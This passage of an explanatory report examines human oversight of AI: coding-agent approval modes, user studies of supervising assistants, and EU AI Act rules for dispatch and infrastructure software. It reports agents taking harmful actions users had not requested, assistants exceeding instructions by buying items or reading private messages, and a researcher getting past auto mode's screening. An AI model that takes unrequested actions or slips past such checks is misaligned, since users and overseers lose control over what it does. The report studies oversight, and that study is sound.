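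A safer check can still lead to more harm if people let the agent do much more. In the August figures, auto mode let through 11% of dangerous commands, and the average tester let through 86%. Agents in auto mode would therefore have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more of them got through. But a developer who catches nine in ten lets through only 10%, so auto mode would let through slightly more than that developer even if the agent attempted no more dangerous commands than before.

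Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the tester study, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so those sessions may have contained more opportunities for serious harm. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged and on how a model graded the harm.

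### Do people look harder when software asks less often?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence against a possible second benefit of screening, that people pay more attention to the few prompts that remain. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

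| | Person approves every action | Model screens first | Person sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. People with fewer prompts were no stricter, approving 46% of the unrequested actions compared with 40% among people who judged everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also do not seem to have spent longer on the difficult cases, since the eight missing prompts saved 22 seconds, or just under three seconds each, about what an easy approval might take.

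Setting rules in advance worked worst, largely because participants put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Yan's later recruits all went into this group, so assignment was not fully random.

Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers, even though the actions were less dangerous. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, the descriptions were in plain language, and the session took about 11 minutes. Participants had also just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. A developer who sees one bad command among dozens of technical ones has none of these advantages. The experiment therefore can't show whether screening would restore attention after months of routine approval, and it gives no reason to rely on screening for that.

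Software could also ask less often by predicting the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues built a model that predicted people's data-sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy, using answers from 205 participants. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. If users approve 97% of prompts, a model that always approves will predict their answers with 97% accuracy but never block a harmful action.

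### The 25% rise in code submissions

Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Fewer interruptions could have this effect, since an agent that doesn't stop for approval can keep working while the developer is away. But Anthropic does not describe the comparison group, and these users chose auto mode before it became the default. Developers with long, well-defined tasks have the most reason to switch it on and might have submitted more code anyway.

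Adoption of command-line coding agents can be uneven. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a Microsoft study (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), found that engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying GitHub's agent than those who had created none. The odds were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it.

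Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied early adopters of two AI coding agents. They used the output of engineers who used neither agent to forecast how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than the forecast. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, they found no effect, which makes the result more credible. But the 24% measures the effect of using an agent at all, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's 25% figure for auto mode, and the similarity is a coincidence.

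More submissions also mean more code to review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half the work week to read all their agents' output. Some of the time saved on prompts will therefore go into later review, or the review won't happen.

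### What people should still check by hand

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. He would rather limit what an agent can reach, so that mistakes do less damage. Later in August, Willison reported that a security researcher had got past auto mode, and again recommended running agents in an isolated environment.

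Isolation does not depend on anyone recognising a dangerous command. An agent without the password to a production database can't delete it, even if someone approves the attempt. The drawback, according to Anthropic's March article, is maintenance, because somebody has to configure access for each new task. Developers also can't isolate an agent from a system they want it to change.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such infrastructure, and that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. Users can apply this advice to particular commands by writing a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running them, even in auto mode.

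Such a rule makes the prompt appear, but the developer still has to read it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. Those who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful with destructive commands and sensitive data. A prompt for a high-stakes change might therefore work better if it showed not just the command but also what would change and whether the developer could undo it.

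## EU rules on human oversight of AI in dispatch and infrastructure

Emergency dispatch centres in the EU will soon have less choice than developers who use coding agents about which AI actions to check by hand. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). This duty applies to dispatch software from 2 December 2027.

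The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An ambulance service that buys a prompt from a software company is a deployer. The Act uses "operator" for these organisations, not for the dispatcher at the screen. Systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes are exempt (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so Article 14 would not apply to a missile system like Patriot.

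### Which prompts are high-risk?

Point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets dispatch priorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that transcribes calls and checks them for signs of a life-threatening emergency, which closely matches the Copenhagen cardiac arrest software. The Swedish ambulance tool sets priorities, so it would fall under the same point.

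A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a dispatcher makes the final decision, because the Commission reasons that classification depends on what the system is for. Article 6(3) exempts some minor tasks, such as preparing material for a later assessment, but a specific recommendation about a case goes beyond preparation. Software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords falls outside point 5(d).

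The exemption also never applies to software that profiles people, and profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health. The Swedish tool estimates each patient's risk from details such as age and recorded symptoms, so it probably counts as profiling.

Showing the advice only after the dispatcher has decided would not clearly help the provider either. The Commission limits the exemption for improving finished human work to refinements. It excludes tools that propose a substantially different answer, yet a second opinion is useful mainly when it differs from the dispatcher's decision.

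Point 2, on infrastructure, is narrower and covers only "safety components" in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not list air traffic control or chemical plants, although McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that AI in regulated products, such as those for civil aviation or rail, may be high-risk by another route. Article 14 does not apply directly to aviation and rail products, because the EU plans to write corresponding requirements into the laws for those sectors.

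In July 2026 the EU amended the definition of a safety component. It now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and components whose failure endangers them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amended Article 6 excludes systems used solely for user assistance, optimisation, efficiency or convenience. The Commission's draft adds that the company using the system must be one that a member state has identified as a critical entity.

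Many advisory tools in grid control rooms may therefore fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these draft examples:

| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | No |
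| Forecasts demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Translates between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes |

A provider would probably struggle to tell the first two apart reliably. TenneT's GridOptions could count as either. It helps operators prevent overloads that might spread, but it only gives advice, usually hours ahead.

The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. That reasoning leaves out omission errors. Operators who rely on the warnings may stop checking for problems themselves, as the students with Skitka's monitoring aid apparently did. The exclusion is easier to defend where independent protection would catch a missed outage, and the Commission takes backup systems into account. But it published these examples in May, before the definition changed, and the final version may differ.

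### Article 14, clause by clause

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, as amended in July and reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to take. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), oversight is particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and risk management. A provider therefore can't rely on dispatchers to make up for inaccurate software.

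Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under clause (a), the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and watch for unexpected performance. In Copenhagen, dispatchers would have needed to know how often the alerts were false and which calls the software handled badly, and they could not have learned either from a single figure for overall accuracy.

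Clause (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because awareness does not reliably change behaviour. Students in Skitka's study still followed many wrong directives after a lesson on automation bias.

Clause (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. The red and orange confidence marks in the Swedish trial might not meet this requirement, because dispatchers treated them almost alike.

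Clause (d) comes closest to describing a dismiss button. It requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A workplace rule that dispatchers must obey every alert would defeat this clause even if the button worked.

Clause (e) of Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Dispatchers can switch off an advisory prompt and continue by hand, but stopping software that acts on its own, like Swissgrid's Autopilot, is safe only if operators can still do its job. Article 14 does not ban systems that act unless an operator vetoes the action, and it sets no minimum time for the veto.

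The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Deployers may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act has no such rule for dispatch software, and a second dispatcher might not help much. Students in Skitka's study followed as many wrong directives in pairs as they did alone.

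### What the dispatch centre must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a dispatch centre, as a deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority ought to mean that a dispatcher can dismiss a suggestion without a supervisor's permission, and support ought to include enough staff to leave time for checking, though the article does not specify either.

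The July amendment relaxed a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. The training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems did not change (see the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

The centre must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately, including a malfunction that indirectly leads to a death. To learn of such deaths, it would need the feedback on patients' outcomes that Copenhagen's dispatchers lacked.

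Deployers must also inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, a duty that is poorly suited to emergency calls. Article 26 does not specify how to inform them. If call-takers took five seconds to do this in each call, a centre with Copenhagen's 130,000 calls a year would use about 180 hours a year, and callers reporting a cardiac arrest would lose five seconds they could not spare. A general public notice would be more sensible, if the authorities accept it.

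Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes an exception for specified critical infrastructure.

### Later deadlines and unfinished guidance

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the regulation entered into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

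Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes a further grace period for systems already on the market. This period generally lasts until the provider significantly changes the system's design, although the 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A dispatch centre that installs a prompt in 2027 could have more time to comply than one that installs the same prompt in 2028.

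The postponement was partly due to a delay in preparing technical standards. If a provider follows an official harmonised standard, its system is presumed to comply. Without such a standard, the provider has to argue for its own interpretation of "effectively" in Article 14.

The Commission's draft guidelines cover which systems are high-risk, not how to oversee them, so they do not fill this gap. Consultation on the draft ended on 23 July 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Separate guidelines on the requirements are still to come, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The classification guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

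### Would a dismiss button be enough?

Suppose a company sells software to a regional dispatch centre. The software listens to calls already classed as priority 1, and when it estimates that a patient can wait, it displays "Lower to priority 2?" with one button to accept and another to dismiss. The centre gets 1,000 of these prompts a month, and 50 are wrong.

The software is high-risk because it helps set priorities and makes a specific recommendation. The dismiss button meets much of clause (d), but it would be hard to call the oversight effective because of the button alone. If call-takers follow 60% of wrong prompts, they will wrongly lower the priority of 30 patients a month, even though they could dismiss each prompt.

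On a reasonable reading of Article 14, the provider would have to show at least the following:

- Call-takers know how often the prompt is wrong and which calls it handles badly.
- They can see what the estimate rests on, such as the caller's words, and understand that it is only an estimate.
- They can switch the software off without disrupting calls or changing anyone's priority.
- Under a normal workload, they dismiss most wrong prompts and still accept most right ones.

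The last point needs testing. The provider could have 40 call-takers each handle 50 prompts in simulated calls, with 5% of the prompts wrong, as in live use. If call-takers followed 20 of the 100 wrong prompts, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 13% to 29%, treating the cases as independent. At a rate of 20%, the centre would wrongly lower the priority of ten patients a month instead of 30.

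The Act does not determine whether ten is acceptable. That depends on how many patients get an ambulance sooner because of the correct prompts, and on how many mistakes call-takers make without the software. A provider could also mislead the authorities by reporting only how often call-takers rejected wrong prompts, since a call-taker who dismissed every prompt would get a perfect score.

Now suppose the company adds a ten-second countdown, after which the software lowers the priority by itself, and call-takers are too busy to look at 30% of the prompts. Under the original consent design, patients whose prompts go unread stay at priority 1, and call-takers wrongly lower seven of the other 35 who should have stayed there. Under the veto design, which has the same buttons, the software also wrongly lowers 15 patients whose prompts nobody read, for a total of 22. The provider would have great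 difficulty arguing that call-takers can effectively oversee prompts they have no time to read.

### Does the law assign people a task they do badly?

Critics object that the Act relies on human checking despite evidence that people are often poor at it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the complaint that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". According to HumanXAI (2026), Melanie Fink's analysis of Article 14 finds that automation bias and limited human attention significantly weaken oversight in practice. The cases of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine and the testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands strongly support this objection.

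A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, adds that people come to trust accurate software and then notice fewer of its failures, which makes better systems harder to supervise. The post's claim that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems is not true of the adopted text, which names automation bias in clause (b).

However, harm doesn't necessarily increase when supervision gets harder. If wrong advice falls from 15% to 5% of cases, but people follow 60% of it instead of 30%, accepted errors still fall from 4.5% to 3% of all cases. The danger is greater when accuracy later drops, for example after a software update, and people trust the advice as much as before.

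The main reply to the critics is that Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively, not just the presence of a person. Evidence that dispatchers miss most of a prompt's errors therefore counts against that prompt. Article 14 also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines partly by foreseeable human behaviour. It is highly foreseeable that a busy call-taker will click "accept" without reading, so a provider should not be able to put all the blame on the call-taker.

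This reply fits the text better than the critics' reading does, but it works less well when no design would let people recognise the errors. The Swedish dispatchers, for example, could not measure a waiting patient's vital signs, however clear the display. A strict reading of "effectively" might then keep a tool off the market even if it improved decisions on average, while a lenient one would accept oversight that catches very few errors. Article 14 does not settle which reading is correct. In such cases, it would be more useful to require evidence that dispatchers and software together do better than dispatchers alone.

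Enforcement may also reward good paperwork more than effective oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* finds that organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Unless the coming standards or guidelines call for tests with deliberately wrong suggestions, a provider could offer a dismiss button and a training slide about automation bias as evidence of human oversight, and the authorities would have no agreed measure for rejecting them.
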